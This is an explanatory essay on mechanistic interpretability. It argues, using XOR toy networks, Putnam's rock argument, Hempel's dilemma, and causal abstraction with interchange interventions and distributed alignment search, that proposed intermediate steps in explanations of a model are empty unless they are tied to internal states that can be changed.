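# Unconstrained intermediate steps in explanations of AI model behaviour: when they are empty and what makes them testable

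## What it means to explain a model's behaviour by intermediate steps

Artificial neural networks, the programs behind language models such as ChatGPT, acquire their abilities through training on data, not from instructions that someone wrote. Developers can read every number inside a trained network, but the numbers are unlabelled. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of research that tries to work out from these numbers what the network computes. Its explanations mostly describe intermediate steps, in which the model computes one quantity from the input, computes another from that, and then produces its answer.

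In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) describe a language model that refuses a user's request. The refusal may depend on an internal representation of toxicity, or on a superficial feature that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Nobody can tell which from the refusal alone, but a model that relies on the representation of toxicity is much more likely to keep refusing the right requests in situations its developers never tested.

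Anyone who already knows a model's outputs can easily propose quantities as intermediate steps towards them, and the proposal will read like an explanation whether or not the network computes anything of the sort. The value of a proposed step therefore depends on the conditions it has to meet.

### Layers, activations and directions

A model's *behaviour* is the outputs it gives over a stated set of inputs. An *intermediate step* is a quantity that, according to an explanation, the model computes between input and output.

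A neural network has a series of layers between its input and its output. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them using fixed weights, and usually applies a simple function to each sum. The numbers a layer holds while the network processes a particular input are its *activations*, and each position in the list of activations is a neuron.

Weighted sums are linear, so a chain of them is equivalent to a single weighted sum, and a network that did nothing else would gain nothing from having many layers. The further function prevents this by making the network non-linear. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, which is enough.

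Exclusive-or (XOR) is the standard small example of a task that needs an intermediate step. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. For any weighted sum f of the inputs, with or without an added constant, f(0,0) + f(1,1) equals f(0,1) + f(1,0). To compute XOR, both values on the left would have to fall below some cut-off and both values on the right above it. This would make the left side smaller than the right, so no weighted sum with a cut-off can compute XOR.

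Two ReLU neurons between input and output solve the problem, and they can do so in more than one way. Call the following the sum network:

- h₁ = max(0, a + b)
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

On the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), its pair of activations (h₁, h₂) is (0,0), (1,0), (1,0) and (2,1), and its output is 0, 1, 1, 0. The difference network has other insides:

- g₁ = max(0, a − b)
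- g₂ = max(0, b − a)
- output = g₁ + g₂

Its activations on the same four inputs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (0,0), and its output is again 0, 1, 1, 0.

In the sum network, the neuron h₂ holds a AND b, which is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. No neuron holds a OR b, since h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 across the four inputs. But h₁ − h₂ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1, which is a OR b. If we plot each pair of activations as a point (h₁, h₂), h₁ − h₂ measures how far the point lies along the line from the origin towards (1, −1). A line in the space of activations along which the network may store a quantity is called a *direction*. Several directions together span a *subspace*.

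Much interpretability research assumes that networks store quantities along directions, and looks for them there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and lists counterexamples in which a network encodes a quantity non-linearly.

Language models are much larger than these toy networks, and most are transformers, in which each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing what came before. Information can therefore pass a layer unchanged. This makes it easy for the output to depend on the input through a *bypass*, a route that avoids the step an explanation posits. In the sum network, h₁ is also a bypass if the posited step is a AND b, held in h₂.

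Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. Such a *randomly initialised network* has the same layers as the trained one, and its activations still vary with the input, but it has learned nothing about the task. Training then gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are correct.

### One behaviour, several sequences of steps

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour that someone constructs after observing it. A complete one has two parts, which Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call the "what" and the "where" in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The "what" is an algorithm with intermediate steps. The "where" assigns each step to part of the network and specifies which activations correspond to each value of that step. In their example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, some parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last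 part checks that there are four right angles.

An algorithm that reproduces a model's outputs does little to establish which intermediate steps the model uses, because different steps can produce the same outputs. For example, XOR can be computed as (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), meaning "at least one, but not both", or as (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), meaning "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

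| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two formulas have different intermediate columns but the same last column. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that compute XOR using AND, OR and negation, allowing up to three operations in depth and ignoring reorderings.

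The accounts rule out some networks once they specify where the intermediate values are held. For example, the claim that the middle layer holds a OR b and a AND b is true of the sum network but false of the difference network. The difference network has the same activations for (0,0) as for (1,1), but a OR b is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second, so no function of those activations, linear or not, could recover it. The sum network cannot hold a AND NOT b in its middle layer, because it has the same activations for (0,1) as for (1,0).

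In a larger example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of naming the indirect object. Given text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana".

Here too, more than one sequence of steps would work. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm with a single intermediate step, which records whether the giver's name came second in the opening. If it did, the algorithm answers with the first name, and otherwise with the second. The model could instead count how often each name has occurred and pick the one that occurred once. Both procedures always give the right answer on sentences of this pattern.

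An account of how a model *could* produce an answer differs from an account of how it *does*. The first kind shows that the steps it lists are enough for the task, and it gives researchers something to look for, but this is a fact about the task rather than the model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the natural guess was wrong. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and a person might do the sum with ordinary carrying. A small transformer trained on the task had instead learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which re-describes numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. The model's correct sums could not have shown that the carrying account was wrong, because that account would have predicted them too.

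Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it describes the process the model actually uses and does not merely fit its outputs. Definitions of the term vary. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the definition from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in which a faithful account accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Faithfulness matters in practice when inputs change. Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical input–output behaviour may rely on different things, one on features that generalise and the other on a brittle shortcut, and that a test on which both score well cannot distinguish them.

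### Changing an internal part

Looking for a quantity in the activations helps in giving a faithful account, but it is not enough. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes information that is present in a network from information that later computation uses. In the toy networks, suppose we append the sum network's two neurons to the middle layer of the difference network and give them no outgoing connections. Anyone who inspects the layer will now find a OR b and a AND b, but neither affects the output. *Parasite Features* describes a similar construction, in which a copy of an English language model has one extra neuron that registers the gender of a sentence's subject but feeds into nothing. The copy and the original behave identically on all inputs.

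To find out whether a part matters, researchers intervene on it by setting it to a value it would not otherwise have taken and letting the rest of the network run. *Ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average, or to the value it takes on another input. Ablating the idle neurons changes nothing, while ablating working ones changes the output. If h₂ in the sum network is set to zero on every input, the outputs become 0, 1, 1, 2. If outputs above one half count as 1, the network now computes OR and errs only on (1,1), as expected after losing a part that supplied a AND b. In the difference network, setting g₂ to zero produces an error only on (0,1). A single ablation therefore distinguishes two networks that no input could tell apart.

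However, the replacement value can change the result. When h₁ is set to zero, the sum network never outputs a 1, so it errs on (0,1) and (1,0). When h₁ is set to 1, its average over the four inputs, the outputs are 1, 1, 1 and −1, and the only error is on (0,0). Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement value also significantly affects which parts of real models appear influential.

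A clear effect shows that the part matters for the output, but Hu and colleagues point out that the same effect may fit several accounts of what the part does. When researchers ablate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text, later parts can also partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured change then combines the contribution of the ablated part with the network's response to losing it.

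Some stricter methods also use ablation. Researchers ablate everything outside a small subset of the model's parts, called a circuit, to see whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour. Others use interchange interventions, in which they copy an internal value from the model's run on one input into its run on another, then compare the new output with the one the proposed algorithm predicts.

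### When an explanation is uninformative

An explanation of a network's behaviour is *uninformative* if it would pass its test for every network with that behaviour, whatever the network was like inside. Passing the test is then no evidence about which of those networks is being explained. Sutter and colleagues use the word in much this sense in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where they call a standard for matching algorithms to networks "trivial and uninformative" if it lets any algorithm count as a description of any network.

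An uninformative explanation can still be true. If the only test is agreement with the outputs, the explanation that a network computes a OR b and a AND b and then combines them passes for both the sum network and the difference network, although it is true only of the sum network. Anyone who believes it of the sum network because of that test is right by luck. If both quantities must also be recoverable from the middle layer, the difference network fails. This requirement is still weak, since the version with two idle neurons meets it, but it rules out at least one network with the right behaviour.

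## Why steps that can be added freely explain nothing

Suppose someone claims that a chatbot refuses certain requests because it first estimates the user's age, then processes the request and decides. This claim fits every recorded refusal. A claim that the chatbot first estimates the user's shoe size would fit them too, because the decision can still depend on the whole request, whatever the estimate is.

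### The argument in general form

Let x be an input, f(x) the model's output on it, and s(x) the value of the posited step. According to the explanation, some rule g combines the input and the step into the output, so that f(x) = g(x, s(x)) for every x. Such a rule exists for any s, because we can define g(x, v) = f(x) for every value v. Any step therefore fits any behaviour when the rule can also use the input, so its fit is no evidence that the model computes it.

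Requiring g to use the step does little to fix this. Suppose the step s(x) and the output f(x) are each either 0 or 1, and let r(x) be 1 on exactly those inputs where they differ. Then f(x) = s(x) XOR r(x), and changing the step would change the output on every input. But r(x) is computed directly from the input and only makes up the difference between the step and the output. If f is a XOR b and the step is a AND b, then r is a OR b, which looks like a reasonable explanation. If the step is always 1, then r is the exact opposite of XOR and the step only flips it back, but this meets the requirement just as well.

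A bypass can also carry only part of the input. If the output can depend directly on a but not on b, the step must supply the remaining information needed to determine the output. For XOR, only four steps do this: b, a XOR b, and their negations.

### Counting the steps that fit XOR

The counts here are arithmetic on the XOR example, not published results. Two bits give four possible inputs, and a binary step assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible steps. With a full bypass, where the output can also depend directly on both input bits, all 16 steps are consistent with the XOR behaviour.

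Without a bypass, the output depends only on the step, so f(x) = g(s(x)). Inputs with different outputs must therefore have different step values, which means (0,0) and (1,1) cannot share a value with (0,1) or (1,0). Because a binary step has only two values, XOR and its negation are the only 2 of the 16 possible steps that qualify. These are hardly intermediate steps, since one is the output itself and the other is its opposite.

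Most explanations propose more than one step. With k binary steps, each input gets one of K = 2ᵏ possible strings of k bits. If (0,0) and (1,1) share a string, which can happen in K ways, each of the other two inputs may have any of the K − 1 remaining strings. If they have different strings, which can happen in K(K − 1) ways, each of the other two may have any of the K − 2 remaining strings. The number of lists that fit is therefore K(K − 1)² + K(K − 1)(K − 2)².

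| Steps | Possible lists | Lists that fit | Share | Of those, lists that tell all four inputs apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 12.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 84 | 33% | 24 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 2,408 | 59% | 1,680 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 50,640 | 77% | 43,680 |

The order of steps matters, and a step may appear more than once. With ten steps the share is 99.6%, and each added step makes the explanation rule out less.

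Part of the reason is that an extra step never spoils a list that already fits, since g can ignore it. The other part, shown in the last column of the table, is that g can recover the whole input from any list that gives every input its own string. The simplest case is the pair of steps "a" and "b", which copies the input and leaves g to compute the output. Among lists of four steps that fit XOR, 86% give all four inputs different strings. Forbidding a direct connection from input to output doesn't remove this bypass, because the steps themselves carry the whole input to g. The steps must also carry less information than the input, or be penalized for what they carry, which is one motive for penalizing an explanation's length.

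Even a short list allows substitutes. If s fits, so does any relabelling of its values, provided that g undoes the relabelling. The psychologist John Anderson made a far more general version of this point in 1978, when his colleagues were debating whether people think in mental pictures or in sentence-like descriptions. A theory specifies both a form of representation and the processes that operate on it. Anderson argued that a change in one can compensate for a change in the other, so a theory of pictures and a theory of descriptions can imply all the same behaviour. He thought only decisive physiological data could settle the debate.

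### Steps added to rescue an explanation

A step may also be suspect because of when someone added it. Suppose a researcher explains a model's answers on the indirect-object task by saying that the model counts the names and picks the one that has occurred once. The researcher then tries "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Juana thanked Kristi. Kristi gave it to", and the model continues with "Juana". The explanation yields no answer here, because Juana has occurred twice and Kristi three times.

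The researcher could now add a step that recognises difficult sentences and supplies the right name. No result could count against this step. Or the researcher could propose that the model picks the less frequent name. This is also a response to failure, but it can be tested on other sentences, and it is wrong if the model picks the more frequent name there. Philosophers of science call a repair *ad hoc* when it does nothing except save the theory, and by that standard only the first repair is ad hoc.

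This is a different fault from positing a step that would fit anything. Nothing the chatbot does could contradict the story about the user's age, so that story never needs rescuing. The counting explanation did rule something out, and the worry is that its defender stopped ruling it out once the evidence contradicted the explanation. Writing the explanation down before the test guards against this, but it doesn't help with the story about age, which is just as empty when written down in advance.

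### Finding any computation in a rock

Philosophers encountered freely chosen steps in a debate about the mind. Many cognitive scientists hold that having a mind means carrying out the right computation. Hilary Putnam attacked this view in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, carries out every computation of a certain basic kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, quotes Putnam's argument and criticizes it in detail.

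The computations in question are those of finite-state automata, machines with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example simply alternates between two states, A and B. To find it in a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, he proceeds as follows:

1. He considers the rock's complete physical state at each moment, and argues that it never repeats, because signals from natural clocks keep reaching the rock.
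2. He divides the period into seven one-minute intervals. Let s₁ be the collection of all states the rock passes through in the first minute, s₂ those of the second, and so on up to s₇. Since no state repeats, the collections do not overlap.
3. He defines a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇" and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. He maps a to A and b to B. Over the seven minutes the rock now goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, exactly as the automaton does.

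Putnam would only need to group the intervals differently to get another automaton. The rock provides only a series of states that never recur. Everything else comes from the grouping, which Putnam chooses knowing the whole run, much as g in the general argument can be whatever the behaviour requires.

John Searle reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he claims that the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of molecular movement in the wall has the same formal structure as the program. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any that the brain runs. In a 1992 book, Searle concedes that a tighter definition of computation that includes causal relations between program states could probably block this result.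 He thinks the deeper problem would remain, because in his view nothing is a computation until an observer interprets it as one.

### What the rock would have done

Chalmers thinks the tighter definition solves more than Searle allows. He objects that an automaton's rule covers what *would* happen as well as what did, so A must lead to B however the system gets into A. Putnam's construction does not guarantee that b would have followed a if conditions around the rock had been slightly different at 12:03. An automaton may also have states that never come up during a particular run, and the construction matches these to nothing in the rock. It therefore captures only a trace, meaning the sequence of states from a single run. Chalmers does not object that Putnam's groupings are unnatural, because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would rule them out.

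Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers by defending the weaker result that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. This is still a problem for explanations of models, because a set of recorded inputs and outputs is also finite, and an explanation that only has to match it is as unconstrained as the claim that a rock implements an automaton.

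However, Chalmers himself shows that the demand for counterfactuals is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that runs through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the other dial settings provide spare states to match with the automaton states that the run never reached. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that automata without input have too little structure to describe a mind.

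Automata with inputs and outputs are more like language models. For these, Putnam claims only that a system with the right input–output behaviour implements the automaton, whatever happens inside it. Chalmers compares two machines to show how permissive even this claim is. One outputs 0 for every number. The other exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, then outputs 0 either way. Their behaviour is identical, but most people would deny that the first machine is testing for primes.

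Putnam's construction again fails on inputs that the system never received. But Chalmers finds that it succeeds for any system with a dial and an *input memory*, a part that records every input so far. Each record is a distinct physical state, so we can label it with whatever state the prime tester would have reached on the same inputs. The labels are then correct even for inputs the system never received, so a machine that always outputs 0 counts as a prime tester once it has a recorder and a dial. The recorder has the same role as x in g(x, s(x)). It preserves the whole input, so every possible step is some function of its contents, and the machine's output need not depend on the recorder.

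Chalmers considers requiring that the recorder make a causal difference to the output, but he doubts that this would work, because the calculation in the genuine prime tester makes no difference to the output either. This is a problem for a theory of which computations a system performs. It matters less for explaining behaviour, because a primality test that never affects the output is not why the machine outputs 0, even if the test is real.

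Chalmers's own solution is to give the states parts. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of values, like the contents of a row of memory cells. A physical system implements it only if each item in the list has its own region of the system and every combination of values leads to the right next state. Putting a recorder in each region no longer helps. If we replace one region's contents with those from another run, that region's next value usually has to depend on what the other regions hold, which separate recorders cannot achieve. Each region would also have to record the contents of all the others. A system with three regions would then triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size. Chalmers considers such systems logically possible but physically impossible, and he would still like a further condition to exclude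 them.

The separate regions are essential to this reply. Chalmers shows that if any grouping of the system's overall states may count as a "part", the stricter conditions become no stricter than the ones a recorder could satisfy. But he also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since computers with virtual memory move a value from place to place. The requirement is also a problem for neural networks, because a quantity stored along a direction may be spread over many neurons that hold other quantities too. Researchers who drop it need another limit. The 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues shows that without one, practically any network implements any algorithm with the same behaviour. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe this result as an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones.

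### Whether a working step is needed at all

A step that does lead from input to output faces the opposite objection, that we could leave it out. *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, by the philosopher Carl Hempel (1958), discusses this objection for science in general. It cites the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who thought psychologists should ignore unobserved links between a stimulus and a response. If the stimulus determines the middle link and the middle link determines the response, then some law connects the stimulus to the response directly. In the notation above, if f(x) = g(s(x)), we can write down f and leave out s.

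Hempel turns this into a dilemma in which theoretical terms are unnecessary either way. If they connect observable things, a direct law could replace them, and if they do not, they are useless.

He grants much of this. The logician William Craig had found a way to replace a theory with one that has exactly the same observable consequences but no theoretical terms. The method works, roughly, by making each of those consequences an axiom. The list of axioms is always infinite, and Craig himself said that it provides no genuine insight. A complete table of a model's outputs would replace its intermediate steps in much the same way.

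Hempel's main answer is that theories also support conclusions that do not follow by deduction. He imagines a small theory in which white phosphorus smells like garlic, dissolves in turpentine, vegetable oils and ether, and burns the skin. It also ignites in air warmer than 30 °C. None of the five symptoms proves that a substance is white phosphorus, since other things may share them. Under the theory, then, no observation can be deduced from another, and Craig's substitute for the theory is empty. But a chemist who finds all five symptoms in a sample has good reason to think that it is white phosphorus, the unobserved middle term, and therefore to predict that it will catch fire.

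Philosophers argued over this answer for years, partly because inductive support does not pass along a chain as deduction does. Learning that a playing card is red makes it more likely to be the ace of hearts, but no more likely to be an ace. The prediction about fire therefore needs the five symptoms to make white phosphorus probable, not just more probable than before. Lutz's *On Hempel on Hempel* records that Hempel later called the general picture of scientific theories behind the essay misleading in several respects, but the phosphorus example does not depend on much of that picture.

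Another of Hempel's examples is very close to the free step. He takes some well-established generalisations about how animals learn, L, and the postulates of a non-Euclidean geometry, P, with their terms left uninterpreted. He then connects them with the sentence "if P, then L". Together, P and this sentence imply everything in L, so the geometry "explains" learning. Any other P would have worked as well, because whoever writes the connecting sentence already knows L. Hempel argues that a good theory needs more than a link to observation. Its observable consequences must also be well confirmed, and it must organise them simply and suggest further laws.

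### What gives a step content

XOR has only four possible inputs, so once we know their outputs there are no new cases to predict. A proposed intermediate step is therefore testable only if it makes a claim about what happens inside the network.

Removing the bypass is one way to exclude steps, but real networks seldom allow it. Another is to limit how the output can use the bypass. In the sum network, h₁ holds a + b, and XOR is 1 exactly when a + b is 1. If g may be any function, h₁ is sufficient by itself and all 16 steps fit alongside it. But the network's last layer computes only a weighted sum. For h₁ plus some multiple of s(x) plus a constant to equal XOR, the last two terms must add up to −2 when a and b are both 1, and to 0 on the other three inputs. Only a AND b and its negation make this possible, so the limit excludes 14 of the 16 steps, as many as removing the bypass would.

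Another condition is independent measurement, which means deciding how to read the step's value without consulting the behaviour that the step is supposed to explain. Putnam's a and b would fail this condition, since only the finished run determines which moments belong to which. "The value of neuron h₂" meets it, and the claim that this neuron holds a AND b could have turned out false. A measurement cannot establish that the output depends on the measured quantity, as the recorder example shows.

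A step also gains content if it has a consequence that could turn out to be false. Suppose two researchers agree that h₂ in the sum network holds a AND b, and that the output also depends on a OR b, which is 1 whenever h₁ is above zero. One thinks the network outputs 1 when exactly one of these is 1. The other thinks it outputs 1 when a OR b is 1 and a AND b is 0. These rules differ only when a AND b is 1 and a OR b is 0, which no input can produce. But if the researchers force h₂ to the opposite of its normal value, the first should expect 1, 0, 0, 1 on the four inputs and the second 0, 0, 0, 1. The network produces −2, −1, −1 and 2. Counting anything above one half as 1, this is 0, 0, 0, 1, so the first researcher is wrong.

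## Tying each step to an internal state that can be changed

Forcing h₂ to the opposite of its normal value settled a dispute that no ordinary input could. *Causal abstraction* turns this kind of test into a general standard. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the two still agree whenever someone changes a step in the algorithm and makes the matching change inside the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) set out the theory in *Causal Abstraction* and argue that it can serve as a common language for most methods in mechanistic interpretability.

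Some popular methods for explaining models don't require each step to correspond to an internal state. LIME, for example, takes one input and fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to the original model's outputs on similar inputs. The tree's branches look like intermediate steps, but nothing connects them to the inside of the original model. Two models that behave the same but work differently inside get the same explanation, which LIME's proponents present as an advantage.

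### Matching network states to algorithm states

The standard example is the *hierarchical equality task*. The input is two pairs of objects, and the correct output is True if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. Psychologists have long used versions of this task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals. Chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can.

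The obvious algorithm is (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄). Its two intermediate steps check whether the first pair matches and whether the second pair matches, and its final step checks whether the two results are the same.

In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues give a small hand-built network for the case where each object is 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of four neurons, here called u and v, and one output neuron y. Each layer multiplies the previous one by a matrix of weights and applies ReLU:

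- u = ReLU(xW₁), where W₁ has the rows (1, −1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1) and (0, 0, −1, 1)
- v = ReLU(uW₂), where W₂ has the rows (1, −1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1, 0), (−1, 1, 0, 1) and (−1, 1, 0, 1)
- y = ReLU(vW₃), where W₃ is the column (1, 1, −0.99, −0.99)

An output of 0 counts as True and anything above 0 as False. The 2025 paper omits the minus signs from the last two entries of W₃, which would make the network wrongly output False whenever the two values in each pair differ. The formula for a larger version of the network in *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs, and with them the small network is correct on all 16 inputs.

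Multiplying out W₁ gives u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are the two neurons of the difference network for XOR. Both are 0 if the first pair matches, and otherwise one of them is 1. The neurons u₃ and u₄ do the same for the second pair.

To compare the network with the algorithm, we need a map from network states to algorithm states, usually written τ. The map assigns each step its own group of neurons, and no neuron may belong to two groups. Here u₁ and u₂ stand for "the first pair matches", and u₃ and u₄ for "the second pair matches". The map also specifies which activations count as which value. A step is True if its two neurons have equal activations and False otherwise. τ ignores the layer v because it corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

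The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under τ if, for every intervention that τ can translate,

τ(state of the network after the intervention) = state of the algorithm after the matching intervention.

### Swapping one step between two inputs

The usual way to check this condition is an *interchange intervention*. We run the network on one input, the *base*, but set the neurons for one step to the values they take on another input, the *source*. We make the same substitution in the algorithm and compare the two outputs.

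Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and (1, 0, 0, 0) as the source, and swap u₁ and u₂:

| Run | u | v | y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | False |
| Source | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | False |
| Base with u₁, u₂ from the source | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | True |

In the algorithm, "the first pair matches" is now False, as in the source, and "the second pair matches" is False, as in the base. The two values are equal, so the algorithm outputs True and the network passes. Both original runs gave False, so the network cannot have passed by copying either run's answer.

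There are 256 combinations of base and source for each step, and 4,096 ways to swap both steps at once from two sources. The network gives the same output as the algorithm in all of them, because v depends only on u₁ + u₂ and u₃ + u₄, and each sum is 0 for a matching pair and 1 for a differing pair. The larger version in *Causal Abstraction* uses three shapes instead of two values, so it has 81 inputs and more than half a million double swaps. Code published with the paper confirms that the larger version also passes.

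### Steps that fit every output and still fail

The algorithm (x₁ = x₃) = (x₂ = x₄) pairs the objects differently, but on inputs of 0s and 1s it gives the same output as the original, since both are True exactly when the number of 1s is even. Nobody could tell from the network's behaviour on these inputs which of the two it uses.

In the network, however, the inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both give u = (0, 0, 0, 0). The new step "x₁ = x₃" is True for the first and False for the second, so τ would have to map the same activations to two different values. Everything after u depends only on u, so no later neurons could hold the step either. We can see the failure in a swap with (0, 0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 1, 0, 0) as the source. Replacing "x₁ = x₃" changes the algorithm's output from True to False, but the network's output stays True whichever hidden neurons we swap, because they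 all have the same values in both runs.

Besides fitting all the outputs, each step now has to correspond to a particular internal state, and changing that state has to have the effect that the algorithm predicts. The free steps in the rock and chatbot examples did not have to meet these requirements.

### Scoring partial agreement

Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share on which they do, called *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA). For n possible inputs and swaps with one source,

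IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)].

Here N(b, s) is the network's output on base b with the step's value taken from source s, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If base and source were always the same input, IIA would be ordinary accuracy. When there are too many inputs to try every combination, researchers sample the combinations. Mueller and colleagues describe IIA as the typical measure for checking an existing hypothesis about a mechanism.

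An IIA is hard to interpret without knowing how often the swaps change the algorithm's output. Suppose we assign "x₁ = x₃" to u₁ and u₂ anyway. The network and the algorithm then agree on 128 of the 256 swaps, for an IIA of 50%. A neuron with no effect on the output would also score 50% as the first equality, because half of the swaps leave the algorithm's output unchanged. On another task, where the algorithm's output changes in only a tenth of the sampled swaps, such a neuron in an otherwise accurate network would score 90%.

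### Why trained networks need an alignment map

Geiger, Harding and Icard built their network so that each step would have its own neurons. Training has no such aim, and it tends to spread several quantities over the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes p AND q. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

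- h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
- h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
- output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, which counts as True if it is above zero

The network is right on all four inputs. If h₁ stands for p and h₂ for q, then replacing h₁ on the base (0, 1) with its value from the source (1, 1) should turn the output from False to True. That value is 0.60, and the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still False. If we first rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are p and q. Replacing the first coordinate with its source value and then undoing the rotation gives 0.08, which is True. The network does represent p and q, but along directions that don't line up with either neuron.

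An *alignment map* is an invertible function that re-expresses a model's activations in new coordinates, with separate coordinates for each posited step. Because the map is invertible, it loses no information, and researchers can swap values in the new coordinates and convert the result back into ordinary activations.

### Searching for the rotation

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds an alignment map by training it. The map is a rotation, represented by a matrix R. (Strictly, R is any orthogonal matrix, so it may also reflect.) The method works as follows:

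1. Choose a layer and decide how many dimensions each step will have after the rotation.
2. Draw a base input and one or more sources. Make the swap in the algorithm and record its output as the correct label.
3. Run the network on the same inputs as far as the chosen layer, and multiply each set of activations by R.
4. Replace the base's coordinates for the chosen step with the source's, undo the rotation, and run the rest of the network.
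5. Measure how far the network's output probabilities are from the label, and adjust R to reduce the difference. Then repeat from the second step with new inputs.

For two steps swapped from sources s₁ and s₂, the new activations are

h* = R⁻¹[P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s₁) + P₂Rh(s₂)],

where h(b) is the layer's activations on the base, P₁ and P₂ keep only the coordinates of the first and second steps, and P₀ keeps all the others. The loss is the cross-entropy between the algorithm's output and the network's output from h*, added up over the training examples. Only R changes. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and so does the algorithm.

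The 2023 paper tested DAS on small networks trained on hierarchical equality, with each object represented by a random list of numbers. The networks solved the task perfectly, even for objects that were not in the training data. For each algorithm, the researchers generated 640,000 examples of swaps to train R. They compared DAS with two methods that assign whole neurons to steps. One tried blocks of neighbouring neurons, and the other used the neuron-by-neuron assignment closest to the rotation DAS had found. The table gives the IIA in the first hidden layer, with a range where the researchers tried several layer and subspace sizes.

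| Steps in the algorithm | DAS | Blocks of neurons | Closest neuron-by-neuron match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 0.88–1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| First equality only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

These scores are the best of three attempts, measured on the examples used to train R, so they are somewhat inflated. In later layers, the scores for both equalities fell to between 0.49 and 0.67, as expected if the network had begun to combine the two.

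The bottom row matters most for the problem of free steps. Its algorithm stores only the first object, and the final rule computes the answer from that object and the other three. This algorithm solves the task perfectly, much as the story about the user's age fits every refusal. Yet its IIA is no better than chance, which shows that DAS did not simply find whatever algorithm it was used to look for.

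DAS does give the hypothesis an advantage, though, because it uses labels from the algorithm under test to search for a rotation that makes the hypothesis come out true. Putnam also chose his groupings of states already knowing the answer, but DAS has to use one rotation for every swap, and a rotation is much more constrained than an arbitrary grouping. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. It could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

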